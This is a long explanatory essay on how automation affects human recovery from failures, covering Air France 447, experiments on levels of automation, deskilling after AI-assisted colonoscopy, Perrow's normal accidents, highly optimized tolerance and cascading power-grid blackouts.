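On the night of 1 June 2009, two co-pilots were flying an Airbus A330 from Rio de Janeiro to Paris while the captain rested. French investigators reconstructed what followed in the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05, and the automatic control of engine thrust disconnected soon after. The aircraft hit the Atlantic 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

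When the aircraft's computers detected that the measured speeds were inconsistent, they also changed the control law, the rules that turn the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Under the normal law, an A330 won't stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. (In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot must lower the nose to recover.) The new law didn't prevent stalls, so the crew had only a warning to rely on.

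Within 11 seconds, the co-pilot who was not at the controls had noticed and said that they had lost the speeds. But the computers' messages listed only the consequences, such as the disconnected autopilot and the changed control law, not the disagreement between the measured airspeeds. The messages also replaced one another quickly on the screen, and an altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds.

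Meanwhile the pilot at the controls had raised the nose, and the aircraft was climbing and losing speed. His colleague asked him several times to descend, but he didn't lower the nose enough. At 46 seconds the stall warning began to sound continuously. About a minute after it began, the original fault had cleared by itself and all three airspeed displays were correct again. But the pilot was still raising the nose, and the aircraft was entering a stall from which it never recovered.

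Neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning, which sounded for 54 seconds. BEA offers several possible reasons. The warning had sounded briefly just after the autopilot disconnected and may have seemed false. The pilot may have thought the stalling aircraft was shaking because it was flying too fast, or he may have held the common belief that this type of aircraft could not stall.

He may also have followed the flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show a pilot how to steer. The bars had disappeared when the autopilot disconnected, but they came back without any action by the crew, in a mode aimed at climbing 1,400 feet a minute. Neither pilot called out the mode change. If BEA is right about the bars' influence, the change helped to keep the nose up.

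The captain returned about 97 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, around the time the stall warning stopped. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, but the measured speeds had dropped below 60 knots. At such low speeds the computers rejected the sensors' readings of the angle at which the wings met the air, which the stall warning needed. Engineers had designed it this way to prevent false alarms. As a result, the warning stopped when the stall became very deep and started again when the pilot lowered the nose. At least twice, he responded to the warning by raising the nose, and it stopped again.

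The BEA thought it was doubtless too late to regain control by the time the captain came back. The crew therefore had about a minute and a half to recover, although the flight went on for nearly three minutes more. They never diagnosed the problem. The captain had to try to diagnose it from a few confused remarks, without knowing what had happened in the previous minute and a half, as Bainbridge would have predicted.

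The procedure for losing the airspeed readings included setting a suitable nose angle and thrust. Neither co-pilot had practised the procedure or flying by hand at high altitude. Crews in earlier incidents had also repeatedly failed to use the procedure, but they had stayed close to their flight paths. A crash was still avoidable after the airspeed data was lost. Until the pilot's early inputs destabilised the aircraft, modest corrections would probably have been enough.

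### Is poor feedback to blame?

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the psychologist Norman (1989) blamed such trouble on automation that was intelligent enough to take over from people but could not handle every abnormal situation or keep its operators informed. He disagreed with critics who blamed too much automation, and argued that designers should make automation either less intelligent or more so.

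Norman drew the same contrast as Woods and Sarter between a silent autopilot and a talkative co-pilot, and supported it with an incident from 1987. An airliner's autopilot was compensating for fuel leaking from one wing without alerting the crew. The second officer mentioned an odd fuel reading, though he didn't know what it meant. His remark led the captain to look around the cockpit and notice that the control wheel was off-centre.

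Norman uses the 1979 crash of a commuter aircraft on Cape Cod to show that the same trouble can arise without automation. The captain had become incapacitated, possibly from a heart attack, but he seldom answered his first officer anyway, so his silence didn't alarm the first officer. In a simulator study by United Airlines, captains pretended to become incapacitated during a landing approach. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground, and the other crew member needed between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem.

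The Cape Cod case shows that a lack of feedback is dangerous whether it comes from a person or a machine, but automation is still part of the problem. Norman explains that automation tends to lack feedback because the equipment works without it, so designers can consider the job finished before they have given the operator anything useful to look at. This makes his position closer to Bainbridge's than his title suggests.

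Norman's diagnosis is only partly right for the MD-88. Rushby tested a version of the problem in which the pilot sometimes misremembers whether the capture is armed. He added a light that was on whenever it was armed, and assumed that the pilot looked at it before every action. With his other repairs in place, no action by the pilot then led to a surprise. But the real cockpit already had a similar indicator, the window that went blank, and the captain turned the wheel a tenth of a second after it changed, too soon for anyone to have read it. An announcement that the autopilot would no longer stop at 5,000 feet could have helped in the next quarter of a minute. Changing the rules so that turning the wheel did not cancel the capture would have prevented the problem altogether.

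Air France 447 fits Norman's argument better. The crew received no message about the cause of the emergency, too many about its consequences, and then a stall warning that reinforced the wrong action. Yet they also failed to act on 54 seconds of correct warning and a shaking aircraft. Norman recognised that people in his own aviation cases had overlooked available information. When he took part in an informal re-enactment of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator, the second officer again missed the position of the wheel, despite having read the incident report. Norman admitted that nobody yet knew how to give continual feedback without irritating the crew.

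In a later essay on automated cars, Norman gave a somewhat different reason for thinking that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there". People who supervise it learn to expect it to do its job. Better displays do not necessarily change that expectation. After Air France 447, BEA recommended that regulators consider requiring an instrument that shows the angle at which the wings meet the air, and that they make pilots practise recovering from stalls by hand at high altitude. The crew had neither the instrument nor the training, so the accident cannot show which would have saved them.

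## How well do people recover when automation fails?

Researchers can't rerun an accident like the loss of Air France 447 with better instruments or different training. In an experiment, however, they can expose many people to the same failure after different amounts of help from automation, and compare how well those people recover.

### Taking back control

*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) reviews research that found people notice changes in a process faster and more reliably when they control it than when they only monitor it. In 1995, Endsley and a colleague had studied how people decide what to do after automation fails. Their participants did a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to a problem. When the program failed, participants who had been out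 of the loop took longer to decide for themselves.

These slow decisions went together with poor situation awareness, meaning a poor grasp of what is happening in a system, what it means and what will probably happen next. People who had kept more control over the task lost less awareness. The experimenters thought awareness most likely fell because people take in information more passively when they watch a program decide.

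Kaber and Endsley then tried ten ways of dividing a task between a person and a computer. Thirty university students sat at a screen on which boxes of different colours and sizes moved towards the centre at different speeds. The students were rewarded for eliminating boxes and penalised for any that reached the centre. They could not eliminate every box, so they needed a strategy. The ten ways ranged from the student doing everything to the computer doing everything. In one of the ways in between, the student chose boxes and queued them, and the computer eliminated them in that order.

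Each student did four ten-minute runs. In two of them, the automation stopped three times at random and the student had to work by hand for a minute. In the other two, the experimenters froze the task at random moments and asked questions about its state.

While the automation worked, students got through the most boxes when the computer helped only to carry out their choices. After it stopped, students recovered worst if they had been working at the two levels that let them queue boxes in advance. They took longer to regain control and dealt with fewer boxes by hand. Kaber and Endsley suggest that these students were thinking about boxes further down the queue and ignoring what was happening at that moment. Endsley and Kaber (1999) conclude in their fuller account, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, that people benefit most from automation that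 carries out their decisions, but only as long as it works.

This result does not fully agree with the 1995 result. At one of the two levels with poor recovery, students understood the state of the task better than students who did everything by hand. So someone may understand the situation and still be slow to act, perhaps because their hands and attention are busy with a different job.

The experiment partly answers Wiener and Curry's question about whether people need time to warm up. These students did, at least after some kinds of automation. But they had nothing to diagnose, because the computer stopped helping and the boxes kept coming as before. An engineer whose service has failed may spend an hour finding out what is wrong before they can take control of anything.

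### The lumberjack effect

Experiments with a few dozen people often produce conflicting results, so researchers combine them in meta-analyses. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that three of them co-wrote. DOA is the degree of automation, meaning how much of the sensing, analysing, deciding and acting the machine does. The lumberjack effect, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder, is the prediction that more automation improves performance and reduces workload while it works but makes performance worse when it fails.

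To test this, the researchers needed to say which of two systems was more automated, so they divided the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In a boiler house, for example, a program might pick out the abnormal readings, name the likely fault, choose a remedy and then close a valve. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of the work within a stage or also took over a later stage. They had no way to rank a system that did a lot at an early stage against one that did a little at a late stage, but none of the 18 experiments compared such systems.

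They then calculated a rank correlation called Kendall's tau for each experiment. Suppose an experiment compares an alarm, a diagnostic aid and a fully automatic controller. People perform best after the alarm fails, and equally badly after either of the others fails. In two of the three possible pairs of systems, more automation goes with worse performance, and the third pair is a tie, so tau is −0.82. If people had also done worse after the controller failed than after the diagnostic aid failed, tau would have been −1. A tau of +1 would mean that every step up in automation improved performance, and 0 would mean no consistent relationship.

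| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, although the one for workload narrowly missed statistical significance. The evidence is strongest for the benefit while the automation works, and weaker for recovery. Of the nine experiments that measured performance after a failure, five found that it got worse with more automation, three found practically no relationship, and one found that it tended to improve. The experiment with the coloured boxes was one of the three that found practically no relationship. Recovery there depended on whether students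 could queue boxes, so it did not change steadily with the amount of automation.

The method also discards the size of each effect. A statistically significant difference between two systems counted the same whether it was one second or one minute. A difference that was not significant counted as a tie, so a small experiment could easily miss a real difference. The meta-analysis therefore supports the claim that more automation tends to make recovery worse, but it gives no estimate of how much longer a recovery will take.

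People's performance after a failure fell most when automation went from analysing a situation to choosing what to do about it. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the average correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a failure was −0.90. The researchers think people who choose their own actions remember and understand the situation better, so they are more prepared to take over.

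This is plausible, and it fits the 1995 finding about passive watching. However, judging by the published results for each experiment, only two of those six measured performance after a failure, and members of the same research group ran both. The boundary is a good hypothesis, but a figure as large as −0.90 makes it look better supported than it is.

The meta-analysis also casts doubt on the popular advice that designers should choose a medium degree of automation to keep people involved. It found no evidence that a medium degree provides the benefits of automation without worse performance after a failure. Its results suggest that designers who worry about recovery should leave people some part in choosing and carrying out actions.

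### Why simple tasks may mislead

Students took part in all but four of the 18 experiments. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, think this makes the meta-analysis a poor guide to complex work. Their paper *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018) examines the four exceptions. Two used military personnel, one on a task outside their expertise and the other on an imagined future task that only partly matched their expertise. The other two used air traffic controllers and airline pilots. With more automation, performance while the automation worked improved in one experiment, worsened in another and did not change in the remaining two.

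Only the experiment with air traffic controllers had measured performance after a failure, and it found no significant effect. So in 2018 there was hardly any experimental evidence about how the degree of automation affects how well professionals recover.

Jamieson and Skraaning also argue more generally that simple and complex systems differ in kind, not just in degree, so one cannot use measurements from simple systems to predict behaviour in complex ones. A student can learn to eliminate coloured boxes in an afternoon, whereas a power station has thousands of interacting parts and operators with years of training, written procedures and colleagues to consult. They also doubt that "more" and "less" automation mean much in practice. A pilot can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the navigation computer in different combinations, which cannot be ranked from least to most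 automated. Several airlines tried to write policies around fixed levels of automation and later gave them up for this reason. At a 2014 workshop for drilling engineers, a speaker asked whether anybody found such levels useful, and nobody said yes.

Jamieson and Skraaning were replying to David Kaber, who had run the experiment with the coloured boxes and had himself become critical of the field. By their account, Kaber was concerned that experiments on levels of automation gave inconsistent results, and he wanted researchers to move away from artificial tasks. He also thought that trust and teamwork might matter in addition to how people process information. But he wanted to refine the models rather than discard them, because they were useful and designers had nothing better. Jamieson and Skraaning objected that the approach was already 65 years old. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages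 & Levels, 20 Years After*, partly sided with Kaber, arguing that changes to the trade-off model could meet some of his concerns.

The lack of a replacement is a weak reason to trust a prediction about safety. But we can't tell from the difference between students and professionals alone whether the prediction is too optimistic or too pessimistic. Professionals have better knowledge to fall back on, but they also work with systems that are much harder to diagnose.

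### A stuck valve in a control room

Jamieson and Skraaning then reported an experiment with professionals in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Eight crews of licensed nuclear operators worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole control room and the behaviour of the plant behind it. They used a computerised system that helped them follow operating procedures. Each crew worked once with no automation of the procedures and once at each of three increasing degrees of automation.

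Skraaning and Jamieson describe the crews' task in a 2024 reply to fifteen commentaries on their work. The crews began with a routine test of the plant's pressure relief valves, which took about half an hour. One relief valve stuck open, and the crew should have noticed this and closed a second valve, called a block valve, to stop the flow. Then, during a disturbance such as an electrical fault or a leak, the relief valves opened to keep the plant safe. The crew now had to close the block valve quickly, before the plant cooled too fast and lost too much coolant. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, the relief valves opened again, and the crew had to deal with the stuck one again. The experimenters prepared four versions of this scenario, with different valves and disturbances, and assigned them at random to the four degrees of automation.

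More automation did not make crews detectably worse at handling the stuck valve, although the lumberjack effect predicts that it should. Workload did not change as predicted either, and situation awareness rose with the degree of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments and again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They put the statistical power of this larger analysis at 0.94, meaning a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed.

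Wickens and colleagues did not think this was a proper test, mainly because the automation kept working when the valve failed. They wanted to see what happened when the aid itself stopped or gave wrong advice. A working aid may well help people deal with a broken valve, and nobody should expect it to make them worse. The experiment also did not measure performance in normal running, so it could not show a trade-off between that and performance during failures. Eight crews might also be too few to reveal a difference.

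Another objection is to how the experimenters measured awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various readings had been, and the experimenters compared these ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues point out that operators can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that the fault recurred throughout the scenario, so operators were judging something they had been working on, and that freezing a realistic simulation to ask questions would have disturbed the work. This is a fair defence of the choice, but it does not show that the operators knew the state of the plant when it mattered, which makes the rise in awareness the least convincing part of the experiment.

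Consistent with the lumberjack effect, the operators reported more trouble with being out of the loop as the degree of automation rose. Wickens and colleagues think Jamieson and Skraaning gave these reports too little weight. Skraaning and Jamieson answer that the reports could reflect unfamiliar equipment or a dislike of automation, and that if opinions settled the matter there would be no need for experiments. Both views are reasonable, because operators may well feel a loss of control before it shows up in their performance, but they may also feel a loss of control that never affects how they perform.

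### What counts as a failure of automation?

In most experiments, the automation fails by suddenly stopping, for no reason the participant could discover. Skraaning and Jamieson call this an elementary failure. In a systemic failure, by contrast, the automation does what it was designed to do but receives bad data or works outside the conditions its designers planned for. They also count breakdowns between people and automation as failures, such as the hidden mode changes that had surprised airline crews.

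On this view, the stuck valve did make the automation fail, because the procedure system could not go on to the next step with the valve in the wrong position. One of the experiment's sharpest critics accepted that many real failures are like this. Skraaning and Jamieson approvingly quote van Paassen and others, who hold that operators regard any loss of the automation's support as an automation failure, whatever the cause. But if every unwelcome result counts as an automation failure, researchers can no longer tell what they are comparing.

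Researchers agree that most experiments are narrow. Skraaning and Jamieson cite a review of 164 studies of automated driving, in which Kanaan and Donmez could match 93 failures to their categories. Only two of the 93 were systemic. The psychologist Shayne Loft added that participants usually get a fixed number of failures at random moments, so they cannot learn when to expect one. In the aviation and defence settings he had observed, people learned where their automation was weak and could often predict when they would need to step in. Laboratory results would then underestimate how well people cope at work. But experiments also tend to include several failures in one session, and people catch later failures better than the first. Operators of very reliable systems may only ever face a first failure, in which case laboratory results would overestimate how well they cope.

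The nuclear experiment is more relevant to recovery than Wickens and colleagues allow. The strong version of the argument about automation is that the *same* fault takes longer to deal with in a more automated system. The experimenters gave crews essentially the same fault at four degrees of automation, and the crews did about equally well. Researchers cannot make quite that comparison by breaking the automation itself, since people working by hand have no automation to lose.

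Yet the experiment left out much of what is supposed to make recovery hard. The valve stuck during a test meant to give the crew a chance to see it. Nothing compensated for the fault in the background, as the autopilot did on the China Airlines 747, and the operators had not spent years relying on the new system. The crews found the task difficult, and some never worked out that they should close the block valve, so the lack of an effect was not due to everyone succeeding. But the result applies to automated procedures and a visible fault, and may not apply to automation that hides one.

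Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Harder They Fall?*, remained sceptical and continued to warn designers against relying on the lumberjack effect in complex work. Wickens and colleagues had conceded that it was an open question whether the effect extended beyond the laboratory. Some other evidence from complex control work is encouraging about automation. Balfe and colleagues, in *Impact of Automation*, found that workload fell as the level of automation rose, even during disruptions, and that participants' performance varied least at the highest level. However, disruptions are not the same as automation failures.

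The evidence favours the lumberjack effect for simple tasks in which a program makes the decisions and then suddenly stops. Jamieson and Skraaning are right that experiments have not established the effect for professional crews in realistic control rooms. But those experiments have not ruled it out either, because there are few of them and they have tested only some kinds of failure. Accidents show that skilled crews can lose track of automated systems, but they do not show that this becomes more likely with each added degree of automation.

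### Do unused skills fade?

Most of these experiments lasted minutes or hours, so they tested whether people lose track of a system, not whether they lose the skill to run it. Bainbridge had predicted both. To test for loss of skill, researchers need to study people who have used automation for a long time.

In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could mostly still fly well by hand, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the flight, such as when they had to work out the aircraft's position without a map display, decide which navigation step came next or recognise that an instrument had failed. Diagnosis depends on these skills. The result suggests that airlines that have pilots practise only hand-flying may be training the skills that have held up best. However,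 the sample was small, and the study tested the pilots at only one point in their careers, so it cannot show how good they were at these tasks before.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs can now mark suspicious spots on the screen, and in randomised trials they have raised the share of examinations in which doctors find an adenoma by about 8 percentage points. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared how well the same doctors worked without AI before and after they had started using it.

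Four Polish centres introduced such a program at the end of 2021. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the program was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, while the doctors were getting used to the program. The 19 doctors had been in practice for more than 27 years on average. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The Hospitalist reported that detection fell at all four centres, but by very different amounts.

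A comment reported by Healthcare in Europe (2025) called this the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. Budzyń and colleagues write more cautiously that exposure to AI "might" reduce detection. They had no comparison group of doctors who never used the program, so other changes that winter could have contributed. The later patients were somewhat younger, which should lower detection, but more of them were men, which should raise it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after AI was introduced.

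The researchers could not adjust for everything. The doctors were also much busier after the program arrived. They did 1,382 of the study's examinations in that period, with and without AI and not counting the first 100 at each centre, compared with 795 before. Tired or hurried doctors may look less carefully whether or not they have used AI. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

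Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have got used to a program that pointed things out, and searched less actively when it was off. "Deskilling" seems unlikely, because they would have had to lose in three months an ability they had built up over decades. The distinction matters for recovery because people can correct a habit much faster than they can relearn a skill.

A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no such decline. It followed one hospital from January 2021 to December 2023. Half of the hospital's examination rooms had a detection program, and patients were divided equally between the two kinds of room. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with the program to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They tracked detection over time with a running total that shows whether a doctor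 is doing better or worse than expected.

In the rooms without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the program arrived got better, and the others showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called the result a reassuring signal. Three years is a much better test of lasting skill than three months, and the hospital used both kinds of room throughout. But this study was also observational, covered a single hospital and excluded examinations by novices. Doctors who regularly work without the program get the practice that Bainbridge thought automation took away, so the result may not hold where AI is always on.

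Both studies may be right if doctors' attention slips soon after AI arrives and recovers with time, but neither was designed to test this. In February 2026, the Japanese team agreed that people should interpret its findings cautiously and that only large, long studies could settle whether AI-supported colonoscopy affects patient outcomes.

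## Why do systems grow more complex once automation can manage them?

When automation makes a job easier, people who run real systems tend to take on more of it. For example, a courier might accept thirty addresses a day in an unfamiliar city because the van has satellite navigation. In experiments on recovery, researchers usually keep the task the same and change only the automation, which rarely happens in real systems.

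Woods and colleagues call this tendency the "law of stretched systems". *Going Solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005), a paper on patient safety, credits the law to Larry Hirschhorn, who put it as "every system always operates at its capacity". As soon as an improvement gives people more control, they stretch the system to get more output, speed or scale, so the extra margin for dealing with trouble does not last.

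A hypothetical airport shows how filling new capacity can slow recovery. Its runway can take 20 landings an hour, and the airport schedules 18. If fog closes the runway for half an hour, nine aircraft are waiting when it reopens. With room for only two extra landings an hour, the queue takes four and a half hours to clear. Then a new guidance system raises the limit to 30 landings an hour. If the airport kept its old schedule, it would clear the same nine aircraft in 45 minutes. Instead, it sells new landing slots and schedules 28 landings an hour. Half an hour of fog now leaves 14 aircraft waiting, and because there is still room for only two extra landings an hour, the queue takes seven hours to clear.

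The same fog now causes a longer delay than before automation, although the guidance system works perfectly and nobody has lost any skill. The airport also lands ten more aircraft an hour, which is why its owners bought the system.

Cook and Rasmussen took their title from nuclear engineering, where a boiler "goes solid" when water fills it completely and leaves no steam to absorb changes in pressure. Similarly, when every bed in a hospital is full, one patient who cannot leave intensive care holds up another who needs the bed after surgery. Running a system at its limit therefore couples its parts more tightly, even if nobody adds a part. Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* extends this kind of worry to civilisation as a whole.

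Hirschhorn's sentence describes a pressure rather than a law, though. The pressure exists wherever spare capacity costs money, and regulators can resist it. Airline accidents became less frequent while traffic grew, so airlines cannot have used up all their safety gains by adding flights. Hirschhorn's sentence gives no way to predict how much of a gain people will use up. Stretching a system also doesn't always make it more complex. The airport became busier while still using one runway, whereas an online shop that doubles its sales may need new warehouses, new payment systems and programs to connect them.

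### Accidents that nobody planned for

After studying the accident at Three Mile Island, the sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984), which bases its theory of accidents on the combination of complexity and tight coupling. A relief valve at the plant had stuck open, but the operators believed it was closed because a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Another instrument led them to think the reactor's cooling system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply when the reactor needed it most. The stuck valve and the ambiguous light were both ordinary faults, but together they misled trained people for hours.

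Perrow argued that such accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. He called them normal because they follow from the way the system works, not because they are common. Engineers can foresee most of the ways a dam might fail, even though it is tightly coupled. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but there is usually time to sort out a problem such as a mix-up over an exam. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, so people must work out an interaction they have never seen while its effects are still spreading.

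Perrow's theory gives a reason to doubt that more safety equipment will solve the problem, because each device adds parts and new ways for them to interact. He also saw a conflict in how to manage such systems. Tight coupling requires central control and well-drilled responses, since there is no time to debate, while complexity requires people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise. He did not think one organisation could do both.

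Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that some organisations apparently could. They studied organisations that ran dangerous technology with very few accidents, including aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power station. They found that a carrier's flight deck had a strict hierarchy for routine work, but at busy moments authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank. Crews trained constantly, checked one another's work and had spare people and equipment. Researchers came to call such places high-reliability organisations.

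Cook (1998), in *How Complex Systems Fail*, supports part of this reply. He says that built-in safety devices stop most failures early and that operators stop most of the rest. If he is right, the number of accidents is a poor measure of how often parts interact badly, because most bad interactions never become accidents.

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of American nuclear weapons. The weapons' safety record looked excellent, but he found many close calls, some involving the warning and backup systems meant to prevent accidents. Nancy Leveson, who helped find the flaw in the MD-88's autopilot, objects to Berkeley's high-reliability theory for a different reason. In *Safety III* (2026), she describes it as the opposite of the systems-engineering approach, in which engineers try to design safety into the whole system.

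Accident records can't easily settle this dispute. Perrow predicted that accidents would happen but not how often, so forty years without one at a particular plant would fit his theory as well as his critics'. The two sides agree more about recovery, since both accept that unexpected interactions are hard to handle quickly. The organisations the Berkeley group studied coped partly because they paid for spare people and constant practice. If the law of stretched systems is even roughly right, there will be pressure to cut that spending whenever things have gone well for a while.

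### From 100 parts to 1,000

A hypothetical example can show how growth uses up the benefit of automation. Suppose a system has 100 parts, each with a 0.1% chance of failing on any given day. The chance that all 100 get through the day is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%, so at least one part fails on about 9.5% of days, or about 35 days a year.

The owners install automation that repairs nine faults in ten. Operators then have to repair faults on only about 1% of days. Encouraged by this, the owners expand the system to 1,000 parts, and operators are back to repairing faults on 9.5% of days.

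As a system gains parts, the number of ways two parts might affect each other grows much faster than the number of parts. Each of *n* parts can pair with *n* − 1 others, which counts every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs.

| System | Parts | Days with a fault for people to repair | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 9.5% | 4,950 |
| With automation, same size | 100 | 1.0% | 4,950 |
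| With automation, expanded | 1,000 | 9.5% | 499,500 |
| Expanded, in ten isolated groups | 1,000 | 9.5% | 49,545 |

The expanded system has as many failures as the original, but each fault is less familiar to the operators. In the original system, they repaired any given part about once every 1,000 days, or roughly every three years. In the expanded system, they repair it about once every 10,000 days, or 27 years, which is about once in a career.

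The calculation assumes that faults are independent. If many parts share a power supply, they will fail together, and bad days will be fewer but much worse. All the parts also share the automation. The expanded system has one fault a day on average, counting those that the automation repairs. If the automation stops for a week, about seven faults pile up, whereas the original system would probably have had one or none in that time.

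The other assumption is that diagnosis gets harder as the number of possible interactions rises. This is plausible, but 499,500 is an upper limit. In most systems, most pairs of parts never interact, and no engineer checks every pair. If each part interacts with only five neighbours however large the system becomes, ten times as many parts produce ten times as many actual interactions, rather than a hundred times as many, and tracing a single fault may be no harder than before.

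Good isolation has a similar effect. Suppose the owners divide the 1,000 parts into ten groups of 100, with a single connection between each pair of groups. There are 4,950 pairs inside each group and 45 connections between groups, which makes 49,545 in all. An operator who can tell which group has failed faces the same 4,950 pairs as in the original system. So growth need not make recovery much harder if the groups stay separate during a failure. But a shared login service can connect groups that look separate on a diagram, as has happened in some large cloud outages.

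### Firebreaks for the expected sparks

Owners put most of their protection where they expect trouble. The physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle worked out the consequences in *Highly optimized tolerance* (1999). The title is their name for systems that someone has tuned to perform as well as possible despite expected hazards.

Their best-known example is an imaginary forest. In a shorter paper with the same main title, Carlson and Doyle used a grid of 32 by 32 sites, each of which holds a tree or is empty. A spark lands on one site. If it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring sites. The yield is the share of the grid that still has trees afterwards, averaged over all the places where the spark might land.

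If a forester plants trees at random, adding more raises the yield only up to a point. When trees fill about 59% of a large grid, a single connected cluster stretches across the forest, and one spark can destroy much of it. Carlson and Doyle instead placed trees one at a time, always on the site that most improved the expected yield, and ended up with compact blocks of trees separated by thin lines of empty sites. These firebreaks allowed yields above 90%, but without them, one spark would burn nearly all of a forest planted that densely.

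Each firebreak takes up space where trees could grow, so the best design has many firebreaks where sparks are common and few where they are rare. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) solved a version of the model exactly and found that the best size for a block of trees is proportional to the frequency of sparks raised to the power −2/3. Where sparks are 1,000 times rarer, the best block is 100 times larger. Each tree in it is 1,000 times less likely to be hit by a spark, but the block has 100 times as many trees, so it burns only ten times less often than the smaller block.

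This is why the losses are heavy-tailed: very large fires are rare, but much more common than they would be if fire sizes followed a bell curve. When the locations of sparks follow a bell curve around one spot, fires at least 100 times as large are about 1,000 times rarer. The forester has in effect traded many medium-sized fires for a few enormous ones, and loses less on average.

The design works only for the sparks it was meant for. If sparks start to land evenly across the forest, they mostly hit the large blocks, because these cover most of the unprotected ground. The chance of a fire of a given size then rises in proportion to its size. A single tree growing in a firebreak can also let a fire into the next block, whereas moving a few trees in a random forest doesn't change the usual size of fires. Carlson and Doyle (2002), in *Complexity and robustness*, call this combination "robust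 yet fragile", which is close to what Woods means by brittleness. They also noticed that good design makes a system look simple from outside, so even scientists underestimate how much its behaviour depends on hidden structure.

The model is a poor guide to real forests, and Carlson and Doyle did not offer it as one. In measurements of real fires, those at least 100 times as large are only about ten times rarer, not 1,000 times rarer as in the model. *Re-inventing Willis* also objects that, in a more general version of the theory, Carlson and Doyle had to assume three other power laws to derive the one for losses. These problems weaken the theory as an explanation of heavy tails. They matter less for the claim that protecting a system against expected trouble can leave it exposed to unexpected trouble, because that claim doesn't depend on a particular formula.

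High performance may not require such fragility. Newman and colleagues recalculated the best design for a forester who dislikes large losses. On a grid of 128 by 128 sites, the average yield fell from 90.4% to 90.0% with a moderate dislike and to 88.8% with a stronger one, but very large fires became much rarer and none destroyed the whole forest. They expected this design to be less vulnerable to misplaced sparks and faulty firebreaks as well, because its largest blocks are smaller, but they did not test this. They also warned that avoiding large losses could reduce performance more in other systems.

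So the worst brittleness comes from pursuing the highest possible average yield, and a forester could avoid much of it by growing one or two fewer trees in every hundred. Owners who face competition may find it hard to leave even that much land unplanted.

### Small blackouts and large ones

The forester designs the forest once, but the owners of a power grid keep rebuilding it. Benjamin Carreras, Ian Dobson and colleagues developed models that include this rebuilding. When a line fails in these models, its load moves to other lines, which may then overload and fail too, in a cascading failure. Over the years, growing demand brings the grid closer to its limits, and after each blackout engineers add capacity to the lines that were involved, which moves the grid back from those limits.

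In these models, small blackouts therefore do some good. *Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics (2020)* describes one such model, which averages about one blackout every three days, and treats blackouts as a way for the grid to release stress. If operators prevent small blackouts and change nothing else, the upgrades stop but the growth continues.

In a hypothetical power grid, ten identical lines share a load equally, each running at 80% of its capacity. If one fails, the other nine rise to 89% and the power stays on. Hot afternoons cause a few small local blackouts, and after each one the company adds capacity. Then it installs automatic controls that prevent these blackouts, so it no longer sees a need to add more. Demand grows by 2% a year. After seven years each line runs at 92%, and if a fallen tree takes out one line, the other nine rise to 102% and fail as well, blacking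 out the whole region.

In this example, large blackouts become more likely only because the company waits for a blackout before it adds capacity. If it added capacity whenever the lines passed 80%, it could use the automatic controls and still keep its margin. Dobson and colleagues were similarly careful in their warning, quoted in *For the Grid and Through the Grid (2010)*, that "some methods" of suppressing small blackouts "could ultimately" raise the risk of large ones. The 2020 model gives the idea only limited support. When random surges in demand made blackouts more frequent, the average blackout became smaller because there were more medium-sized ones, but the pattern among the largest did not change.

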